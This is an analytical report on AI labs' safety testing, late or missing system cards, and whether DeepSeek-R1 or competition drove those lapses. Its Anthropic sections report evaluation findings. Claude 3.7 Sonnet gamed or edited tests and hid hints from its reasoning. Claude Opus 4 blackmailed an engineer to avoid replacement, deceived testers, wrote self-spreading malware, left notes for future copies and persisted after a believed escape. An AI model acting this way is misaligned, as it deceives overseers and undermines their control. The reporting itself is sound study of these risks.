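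### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* has 43 pages, almost half of them on the tests the policy requires. When it came out, OpenAI had not yet published its card for Deep Research and xAI had published none for Grok 3. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a commentary, called "a proper system card" a refreshing change from many recent releases.

Anthropic tested six versions of the model, including two it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. It reported the highest score any version reached to its executives, which reduces the risk that a late change to the model would make the results too low.

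The most important test measured "uplift", the extra help a model gives a novice. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. Scores were thus about 2.1 times as high with the model. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would remain acceptable at an uplift of up to 2.8 times and that an uplift of 5 times would add significant risk. One employee scored 91% with the model, but Anthropic reports that nobody produced a convincing plan without critical mistakes.

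In cybersecurity, the model solved 13 of 23 easy exercises and 4 of 13 medium ones, so Anthropic did not run the hardest ones. The model also stole all the target data from two of three simulated networks when given software that handled the technical details of an attack. Anthropic concluded that ASL-2 was still enough, but saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

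The card also reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly failed to write a program that passed its tests, it sometimes wrote code that returned the expected answers for those tests only, or changed the tests. User trials had missed this behaviour, but automated monitoring of the training found it, and Anthropic partly fixed it before launch.

In another experiment, Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the model mentioned it in its written reasoning only 30% of the time on one set of questions and 19% on another. Anyone who reads a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour would therefore often miss what caused an answer.

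On launch day, Anthropic was still testing whether the model could sabotage its developers' work, for example by undermining safety tests. It promised to publish the results later.

The American and British governments' testing institutes examined the model before release, and Anthropic used their analysis in its decision. METR had a much smaller role, and Anthropic mentions it only as one of three organisations that received the capabilities report for comment. OpenAI, by contrast, gave METR seven days with GPT-4.5 before releasing that model in the same week as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The card omits the institutes' findings and the length of their access, so outsiders cannot judge whether they had enough time.

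### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two Claude 4 models runs to 123 pages. In a blog post also titled *System Card*, Willison (2025) called some of its notes "particularly spicy". For the first time, Anthropic carried out a broad assessment of whether a model might act against its developers' wishes.

In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer was having an affair. Even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values, Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing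 pleas to decision-makers.

Apollo Research tested an early version of Opus 4 and found that it deceived people more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. The model tried to write self-spreading malware and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, even internally.

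Anthropic had noticed similar behaviour and attributed much of it to the model's readiness to obey harmful system prompts. Early versions would plan terrorist attacks when prompted to, partly because Anthropic had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning data that included harmful system prompts. It restored the data, made other changes to the training and judged the final model about as cautious as its predecessors.

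However, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and inferred from its own similar tests that the problem had shrunk. That is plausible, since most of Apollo's tests used prompts telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", the kind of instruction that the new training addressed. But a second round by Apollo would have been much better evidence, and its warning was serious enough to justify one.

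The American and British institutes again tested before release, and the card again does not give the length of their testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers had access to Claude Sonnet 4 for only one week. Other details also suggest a tight schedule. Anthropic found that Opus 4 usually carried on once it believed it had escaped from the company's servers. Anthropic added training against this behavior so late that the behavior largely remained in the released model. The company also left out one of 40 public hacking exercises, partly for lack of time.

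Anthropic later corrected some of the card's figures for a programming test. The revised *System Card* (2025) opens with a dated list of changes, whereas xAI edited its Grok 4 card without disclosing the changes.

### Why Opus 4 received the stricter safeguards

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3, although it had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The table gives the main results from the two cards. The virology results are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic used two tasks in the second card and scored them differently.

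| Test | Level that matters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant extra risk from 5 | 2.1 (1.53 under a later marking scheme) | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 69.7% | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts | More than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 | 17 |
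| Programming tasks of more than an hour | More than half of 42 | 9.65 | 15.4 | 16.6 |
| Successful runs on a data-cleaning task | 20% | 13% | 28% | 33% |

In the new uplift trial, participants scored 25% without a model, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. The uplift for Opus 4 was below 2.8, so Anthropic could have kept it at ASL-2 based on this figure alone. But each group had only eight to ten people. If the ranges that Anthropic reports are standard deviations and each group had nine members, the true uplift could be from about 1.7 to 3.7.

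Other results added to the concern. Opus 4 scored above 80% on one virology task, and Deloitte's staff found substantially higher risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. But the models did not differ on the 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic could rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4 but not ASL-3.

Anthropic called its decision "precautionary" and "provisional", but it was not optional, because the policy required the company to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic did choose to prepare early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work on the safeguards in anticipation of later models, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not needed them. This preparation probably made the decision much less disruptive, since without it Anthropic might have had to hold back Opus 4.

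The new safeguards against misuse cover only weapons of mass destruction. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, monitor users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous help. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work repeatedly, and did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. The safeguards blocked all the harmful answers when Anthropic reran its biology-related test prompts.

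Anthropic also introduced more than 100 controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A thief who obtained them could run the model without safeguards. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and Anthropic has begun to limit outgoing data traffic to make it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

### The security rule changed eight days before launch

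On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which requires strong protection against most attackers who might try to steal a model's weights, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and employees. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. It defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access.

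Critics objected that Anthropic had relaxed a rule just before it first had to comply. OpenAI had done something similar in April. The day before it released o3, it dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models.

Anthropic describes the change as "a minor revision, amending a footnote". In the policy's change log, it argues that the danger from weapons arises when many people have an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. It adds that so few employees could steal the weights that they hardly affect the overall risk.

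The argument about numbers is incomplete because a single employee could give a great many people an unguarded model by putting the weights online. Anthropic may be right that this is unlikely, but it published no estimate. It also did not say in the change log whether it could have met the old wording by 22 May, which outsiders would need to know to judge its motive. To its credit, it published the old and new wording side by side.

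### Whether the tests support the conclusions

The published results leave more doubt about the two models that Anthropic kept at ASL-2 than about Opus 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on the virology task, where a score below 50% would have ruled out ASL-3. It also exceeded the human baseline on a separate set of virology questions, and Anthropic considered a third test, on laboratory skills, too easy to rule anything out. The company's claim that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold therefore depended mainly on the uplift trial, the experts' judgement and the questions on biological weapons.

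Sonnet 4 also scored above 50% on both virology tasks. Anthropic replied that the scores were below 80%, the level that would show the model needs ASL-3, but the policy requires the company to show that a model does not need it. The uplift figure for Sonnet 4 came from an earlier version that was probably less capable, and Anthropic called these results "initial". The company planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

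The uplift figures also depend on how Deloitte marks the plans. A revised marking scheme lowered the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2.1 to 1.53, while Anthropic kept its limit at 2.8. If the other models' figures changed in the same proportion, the old scheme would have given Opus 4 about 3.5, well over the limit, and Sonnet 4 about 2.3. This rough estimate supports Anthropic's caution over Opus 4 but makes the result for Sonnet 4 less reassuring.

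The tests of whether a model can do long engineering tasks by itself have a similar weakness. Both Claude 4 models exceeded Anthropic's 20% limit on the data-cleaning task, and the company then stopped using that task to rule out this ability. It relied instead on harder tests and on a survey of its researchers, in which none of the four participants thought Opus 4 could fully do the work of a junior colleague. They were probably right, since the model solved fewer than half of the longer programming tasks, but a survey of four employees is a weak check on their own company.

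Anthropic acknowledges many of these limits. It says it is unsure how uplift in a written exercise translates into the real world, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model. In its defence, it says that every participant in the trials made critical mistakes and that an internal team independently criticised the findings before the decision. It withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, but says it shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Other readers have to trust how the company gets from the scores to its judgement that a model is safe enough.

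### Why Anthropic published on time

There is little direct evidence on why Anthropic's cards came out on time. The best-supported explanation is the company's written policy, which requires it to publish when it deploys a model. Staff also have to write up the test results before executives can approve a release, so most of the material for a card already exists on launch day.

But Anthropic had published a model card with Claude 2 in July 2023, two months before it adopted the first version of the policy, so the policy did not create the habit of publishing cards. OpenAI's staff also had to report test results internally before a launch, but the company still released Deep Research without a card.

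Anthropic's slower pace may have helped it publish both cards on time. Its two launches were 87 days apart, while OpenAI had six releases between late January and late April. Fewer launches leave more time for each report and fewer chances to miss one. OpenAI published on time for three of its six releases, and a company with that record would publish on time for two out of two launches a quarter of the time by chance. But a slow pace is not enough, because xAI launched only Grok 3 in those months and published no card for it.

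Anthropic had commercial reasons both to release its models quickly and to document them. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranks the model first among the 94 the group tracked at the time of release, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic could have lost that lead by delaying. But it also presents itself as careful. It advertised the system card in its launch announcement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the policy aims to show that innovation and safety can go together. Releasing the model without a card would have undermined that image. Anthropic therefore had a motive to publish one, but nobody has shown that this motive was decisive.

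The evidence on staff culture is even weaker. Anthropic's policy lets employees report violations anonymously and bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns, but these rules are not evidence of how people behave when a launch date is close.

Anthropic was competing with OpenAI, Google and xAI in the same months and released both system cards on time, so competition did not make late or missing reports unavoidable. Competition may still have contributed to them at the other companies, since one company is weak evidence about causes when it can differ from its rivals in many ways. It may also have affected Anthropic in ways that publication dates do not show, such as the short time Anthropic gave outside testers.

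### The policy of February 2026

In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic had already said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed, or was about to cross, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

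On 24 February 2026, exactly a year after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and cited competitors as a reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that day, has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". Explaining the change, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped to coordinate with governments on safeguards that one company would struggle to achieve alone. It credited the old policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards, including those it built to meet ASL-3.

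Anthropic kept a duty to report in its new policy, which has a section on risk reports with rules for publishing them and for external review.

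## What links the lapses to DeepSeek-R1 and to competition

No company has cited competition as a reason for the lapses of spring 2025, although Anthropic did cite competitors when, in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause. Any case that competition, or DeepSeek-R1 in particular, caused the lapses therefore has to rest on what people told reporters, what the companies wrote and when they launched their products.

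The claim that R1 caused a given lapse combines four premises:

1. R1 made American AI companies feel more threatened.
2. They released products faster because of it.
3. The faster pace cut into testing or reporting.
4. Without R1, the lapse would not have happened.

The claim can be doubtful even if each premise looks fairly likely, because all four have to hold. To take invented figures, if the premises had probabilities of 95%, 70%, 60% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole claim would have a probability of only about 16%. A broader claim about competition in general has the same structure but is easier to support, because pressure from Google, Meta or xAI counts too.

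### How threatened the companies felt

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent proposals to the White House's science and technology office, which was collecting ideas for a national AI plan (OpenAI, 2025). CNBC quoted the company's warning that "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". The Decoder reported that Anthropic also raised DeepSeek with the government and asked it to close a gap in the export rules that let China buy Nvidia's H20 chips.

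Both companies were lobbying, and a shrinking American lead was a good argument for the policies they wanted. Sam Altman had been more relaxed in public on 27 January, when he called R1 "an impressive model" for its price but wrote that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. But in the same post he promised to bring some releases forward, which suggests that the concern was real.

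The evidence for this premise is strong for OpenAI and Anthropic but thin for xAI and for Google, whose submission to the government focused on copyright. The alarm may also have passed quickly. In August, Fortune (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had "briefly knocked OpenAI back on its heels", and described Meta as a particularly aggressive rival. Anthropic published both its system cards on time, so feeling threatened did not always lead to a lapse.

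### Whether R1 sped up any release

In his post of 27 January, Altman wrote "we will pull up some releases". The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* took this to mean that OpenAI would launch some upcoming products sooner. The post is the most direct evidence that R1 changed anyone's schedule, because Altman had the power to change OpenAI's schedule and wrote it one week after R1 appeared.

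But Altman did not name the products. His next sentence, quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, began "But mostly we are excited to continue to execute on our research roadmap". Investors were also selling AI stocks that day, so he had a reason to promise good news whether or not any release dates had moved.

DeepSeek-R1 did not bring forward the launch of o3-mini, the obvious candidate for an early release, though it may have influenced the model's price or publicity. OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, four days after the post, and Mercer and colleagues described it as a response to DeepSeek. But OpenAI had set the launch date before R1 came out. In December 2024, Quartz reported that the company planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after, and that it was inviting outside safety researchers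 to apply to test them. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman announced that OpenAI had finalised o3-mini and would release it in a couple of weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025). He also thanked the outside researchers who had tested it, as Windows Central's *It's very good* reported.

The full o3 came out much later than planned. OpenAI dropped its separate release in February and revived it in April, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Delays GPT-5*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* quotes Altman's reasons for the April change: OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had expected, found it hard to integrate everything smoothly, and wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. None of these reasons concerns a rival, though a company might not admit that a rival influenced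 its decision.

In December, OpenAI planned to release o3 soon after o3-mini, but it released o3 about eleven weeks after o3-mini, so R1 did not make the release earlier than planned. The change of plan in April may explain part of the rush, because it left OpenAI only 12 days between announcing the release and releasing the model.

Deep Research fits Altman's promise best, because OpenAI launched it six days after his post and had not announced a date for it before R1. The company could hardly have built the product in the 13 days since R1's release, but it could have moved the launch forward. That would also explain the missing system card. OpenAI had tied the card to the later release for Plus users, so launching early for Pro users would not have made the card ready any sooner. This explanation fits the dates, but it is a guess that no witness or document has confirmed.

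Google was also launching models more often. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in April that this was part of an effort to keep up with a rapidly changing industry. In the same interview, she explained why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card. Her remark about keeping up is good evidence that competition influenced Google's schedule, but TechCrunch did not report that she mentioned DeepSeek.

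There is moderate evidence that R1 made OpenAI move faster, covering at most a few weeks in early 2025, and almost none for Google or xAI.

### What the dates suggest

The table shows how long after R1 each company launched its product. The fourth column covers only reporting, so it omits the complaints about hurried tests of o3.

| Release | Days after R1 | Known preparation before R1 | Reporting |
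|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 11 | Finalised by 17 January; launch planned for the end of the month | On time |
| Deep Research | 13 | No launch date announced | 23 days late |
| Grok 3 | 28 | Training began about September 2024 | No system card |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | No launch date announced | 22 days late |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | No launch date announced | No system card |
| o3 | 86 | Launch planned for shortly after o3-mini | On time |

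The lapses only partly fit the pattern expected if R1 had been the main cause, with the worst ones coming soon after its release and in the products that competed with it most directly. Deep Research fits this pattern, but o3-mini does not. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a cheap reasoning model like R1, when the alarm was greatest, yet published its system card the same day. GPT-4.1 came about twelve weeks after R1, and OpenAI never published a card for it.

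METR's testing time doesn't follow the expected pattern either, since it rose from seven days with GPT-4.5 in February to 15 with o3 in April. If R1 had shortened METR's access, that effect had ended by the time the Financial Times reported on hurried tests.

By April, OpenAI also had more recent reasons to hurry. xAI had launched Grok 3, Anthropic had launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro 20 days before GPT-4.1 and 22 days before o3. R1 could still have had a delayed effect, for instance if OpenAI changed its plans in January and its safety staff felt the consequences in April. The dates don't rule this out, but they fit pressure from Google at least as well.

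There is better evidence that Google influenced OpenAI at other times. People familiar with the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 said OpenAI had timed it to get ahead of Google, though OpenAI denied this. In his "code red" memo of December 2025, a response to competition, especially from Google, Altman postponed other projects, including a plan to introduce advertising, according to AFP's *OpenAI declares ChatGPT 'code red' over stiff competition* (2025). Competition can therefore delay some products while speeding up others.

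### Which rivals the Financial Times named

The most important testimony that speed reduced testing comes from the eight people who spoke to the Financial Times about OpenAI. The newspaper did not report that they blamed DeepSeek, though many readers believed they had.

Cristina Criddle wrote the Financial Times article, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), and Goldbach (2025) reprinted its text in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. Citing people familiar with the matter, Criddle attributed the lack of time to "competitive pressures". She described OpenAI as racing against big companies such as Meta and Google and start-ups including xAI, but did not mention DeepSeek. The three names may have come from Criddle rather than her sources, because only the words "competitive pressures" are in quotation marks.

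A person testing o3 gave a slightly different reason, customer demand: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper on the record that AI companies were under pressure "to race each other". He was describing the industry and had not witnessed the o3 tests.

Coverage of the article mentioned DeepSeek from the day it appeared. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, added as its own background that the report came amid more competition from "new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek". Three days later, ZDNET's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reported that the newspaper's sources had blamed OpenAI's wish to keep its competitive edge, especially as open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek gained ground. On 16 April, TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing,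 raises safety concerns* (2025) repeated this explanation in similar words.

Other summaries stayed closer to the original. The Decoder and City AM named Meta, Google and xAI, while TipRanks named Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

| Publication | Rivals named | Source given for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | Meta, Google, xAI | Its sources for "competitive pressures"; perhaps the reporter for the names |
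| Investing.com | DeepSeek | None; its own background |
| The Decoder | Meta, Google, xAI | The newspaper's sources |
| City AM | Google, Meta, xAI | None |
| TipRanks | Meta, Alphabet | The newspaper's article |
| ZDNET | DeepSeek | The newspaper's sources |
| TechBriefly | DeepSeek | Unclear |

ZDNET may not have taken the idea from Investing.com, since R1 had been in the news for weeks and a writer could easily have added it independently. Either way, the claim that DeepSeek caused the hurried tests of o3 is a guess by journalists, without the support it seemed to have from eight people with knowledge of OpenAI's testing. The guess could still be right, since Criddle introduced her names with "such as" and "including" and so did not present them as a complete list.

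OpenAI agreed with the newspaper's sources that testing took less time, but denied that it had become worse. It told Criddle that automated tests and other efficiencies had "led to a reduction in timeframes". In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning allowed it to release better models "more often than ever" and that it needed tests suited to this pace. It attributed the pace to technical progress, whereas the newspaper's sources blamed competition.

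Two outside experts blamed competition for the industry's late reports. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first and fastest was "more prevalent than it used to be" and that safety standards were falling across the industry. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told them that companies that could not keep their most basic reporting promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush to dominate the field". A week later, he called Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency", Fortune reported.

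Neither expert claimed inside knowledge or was quoted blaming DeepSeek. Bankston inferred the haste from the missing reports, so his remark isn't separate evidence that haste caused them. OpenAI, for example, argued that GPT-4.1 did not need a system card, and as far as anyone knows, it did not run out of time to write one.

There is moderate evidence that a faster pace reduced OpenAI's testing, and that competition drove that pace. The evidence that it also affected reporting is weaker, because nobody from OpenAI, Google or xAI has said that a safety report was late or missing because staff had no time to finish it. There is no known testimony about DeepSeek's part in either the reduced testing or the reporting lapses.

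### The clause about rivals in OpenAI's framework

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and included a clause about competitors. OpenAI wrote in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Critics saw this as proof that competition determined OpenAI's safety policy.

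In the framework itself, OpenAI attached several conditions. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without safeguards like its own. It may then change the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, but only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
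- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI wrote that it included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Some press coverage made the clause sound more permissive than it is. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, wrote that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical capability, but it applies only if the rival released its model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI would still need stronger safeguards than the rival had. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

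Gary Marcus is a longtime critic of OpenAI, but he had a point when he wrote that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom. A company can lower its safeguards a long way and still keep them slightly above those of its most careless rival. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

The clause is good evidence that OpenAI was thinking about what less careful competitors might do, but poor evidence that it had DeepSeek in mind. OpenAI named no company, and R1, which was only about as capable as o1, probably could not have triggered the clause. OpenAI wrote in the same document that even its own most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks without safeguards. In the introduction, OpenAI gives a more general reason, citing "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models". Anthropic's policy contained a similar provision.

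OpenAI also could not have used the clause to justify that spring's lapses. The clause allows the company to change its safeguards for dangerous models, but not to shorten tests or omit a report. It took effect the day after GPT-4.1 launched and more than two months after Deep Research did.

Companies kept loosening their safety policies long after the alarm over R1. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". A retreat by four companies over more than a year looks more like a response to lasting competition than to one Chinese model.

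### A race in the laboratory

Researchers can study how people behave in a simplified race, though they cannot rerun the spring of 2025 without R1. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them to play rival technology companies, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points, whatever the rival did. If their choices differed, for example, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. When the game ended, the player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2.

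A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

The data did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe less often than those facing 60%. The rate was about 56% in both groups, compared with 64% in the group with a maximum of 10%. Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

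The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players tended to follow their rivals. If both had been choosing Safe and the rival switched to Unsafe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high.

The finding in the title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left the player's first choice out of the calculation (p = 0.113). The pattern reversed after a player's own Unsafe choice, when players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that ignored how previous choices affected this pattern, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

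The experiment has larger limits as evidence about AI companies. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have behaved more safely without one. The bonus for the whole session was at most £5. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an unsafe AI model can harm many people. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the link between one player's choice and the other's next choice may not be causal.

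OpenAI in early 2025 was not like a player who had fallen behind, because R1 had roughly caught up with o1 but OpenAI had already presented the stronger o3. The tendency to follow a rival fits better, since DeepSeek released R1 without a safety report and OpenAI launched Deep Research without one 13 days later. But OpenAI had published a system card for o3-mini only two days before it launched Deep Research. The experiment makes it more plausible that competitive pressure can spread unsafe behaviour, but adds almost no evidence that R1 in particular led to the lapses.

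### Whether the lapses would have happened without R1

The last premise has the weakest support. The best evidence for it would be a schedule from before 20 January 2025 in which a company had planned more testing, or an earlier safety report, than it delivered, but no such schedule is public. The plans that are public are evidence against it, because OpenAI released o3-mini on schedule and o3 later than planned.

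Similar lapses had occurred before R1. OpenAI had rushed its testing of GPT-4o and published the system card 87 days late, and xAI had released Grok 2 without one. Companies that already behaved this way did not need a new Chinese competitor to do so again, but R1 might still have made another lapse more likely or a delay longer.

Competition in general is a better-supported explanation for the lapses than DeepSeek-R1, since accounts of the GPT-4o and o1 launches describe pressure from Google and from investors in 2024. But nobody has shown what OpenAI would have done without a close rival.

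Deep Research is still the lapse most likely to have been caused by R1. If OpenAI had originally planned to launch it for all paying users in late February, with the system card ready, bringing the Pro launch forward would have created the 23-day gap. R1 had little to do with the gap if OpenAI had always planned to launch on 2 February. OpenAI's launch calendar from early January would probably show which date it had planned.

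## Other explanations, tested across companies and years

Without internal documents such as OpenAI's launch calendar, the best way to test the R1 explanation is to compare releases. If R1 was the main cause, lapses should be more common after its release than before, worst at the companies DeepSeek threatened most, and rarer once alarm about R1 had passed. Several other explanations predict different patterns.

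### Old habits and American rivals

The simplest alternative is that the companies kept doing what they had done before R1. This fits xAI best, since it had never published a real safety report. It also fits Google, which released Gemini 2.0 Flash without a model card in December 2024 and did the same with another "experimental" model three months later.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. It had published no separate system cards for GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o mini, which, like GPT-4.1, were cheaper versions of existing models, so the missing card for GPT-4.1 seems consistent with its earlier practice. The lack of a launch-day card for Deep Research seems to be a departure, because OpenAI had published cards for o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini on the day they launched.

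*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* measures how companies behaved before R1, since its evidence ends on 31 December 2024. Its researchers split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of 16 companies, using only what the companies had published about themselves. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60%.

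These scores show that the large developers knew how to document their models before R1. But the researchers asked whether a company had published something, not when, so a late card could count as much as one published on launch day. OpenAI could therefore get the top score even though it published GPT-4o's card 87 days after launch. xAI received no score because it had not signed the commitments.

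Rivalry among American companies is another explanation, and reports of it at OpenAI go back to 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, described a different effect there. Gallagher quotes him as saying the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building.

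Karnofsky was defending Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. He also said he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Still, his account suggests that competition can influence how a company interprets its test results, even if it publishes them on time. Anthropic faced some difficult judgements of this kind in spring 2025, when it kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 under its weaker safeguards although some of their virology scores left room for doubt.

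### A change of US policy on the same day

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Donald Trump took office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Timing alone therefore cannot show whether any change in the companies' behaviour after 20 January was a response to R1, to the new government or to both.

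Biden's order required developers of the largest models to give the federal government their red-teaming results, but not to publish anything. Revoking it therefore removed no duty to release a system card, and the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House remained in place.

Government testing also continued. The American institute examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, had early access to o3 in April and tested the Claude 4 models in May. If the policy change contributed to the lapses, it probably did so indirectly, by convincing companies that nobody in Washington would object to a missing report.

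No known company statement supports this explanation, and later events suggest it was not the main cause. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws and proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks. So the federal government still opposed regulation, but by then most major models came with a safety report on launch day.

### Faster releases, automated tests and departing staff

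OpenAI's safety staff had more launches to handle in 2025. In the 22 months from GPT-4's release to R1's, the company launched six well-known models, or one every three or four months: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1. In the four months after R1, it launched about one a month: o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, and o3 with o4-mini. It also launched Deep Research in that period.

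More launches require more tests and reports. But OpenAI published the Deep Research card on 25 February and released GPT-4.5 with its own card two days later, so it could produce documents quickly when it wanted to. Frequent releases may also result from competition, in which case they are not a separate cause.

OpenAI attributed shorter testing partly to automation, which is plausible for o3. But automation can't explain a missing report, because automated tests should produce results sooner and make it easier to publish on launch day. OpenAI has not published figures on how much staff time automation saved.

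Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, suggest more mundane reasons for gaps in documentation. Engineers, safety teams and communications staff often work separately, and developers have to choose between several overlapping formats. Developers also tend not to update documents when a model changes, which fits the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Mamirov and colleagues present these as general causes and did not test them. The separation between teams does not easily explain why OpenAI published a system card for o3-mini but launched Deep Research without one two days later.

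OpenAI had also lost safety staff. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling very advanced AI, left in May 2024, and the company then dissolved the team. Miles Brundage left in October. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

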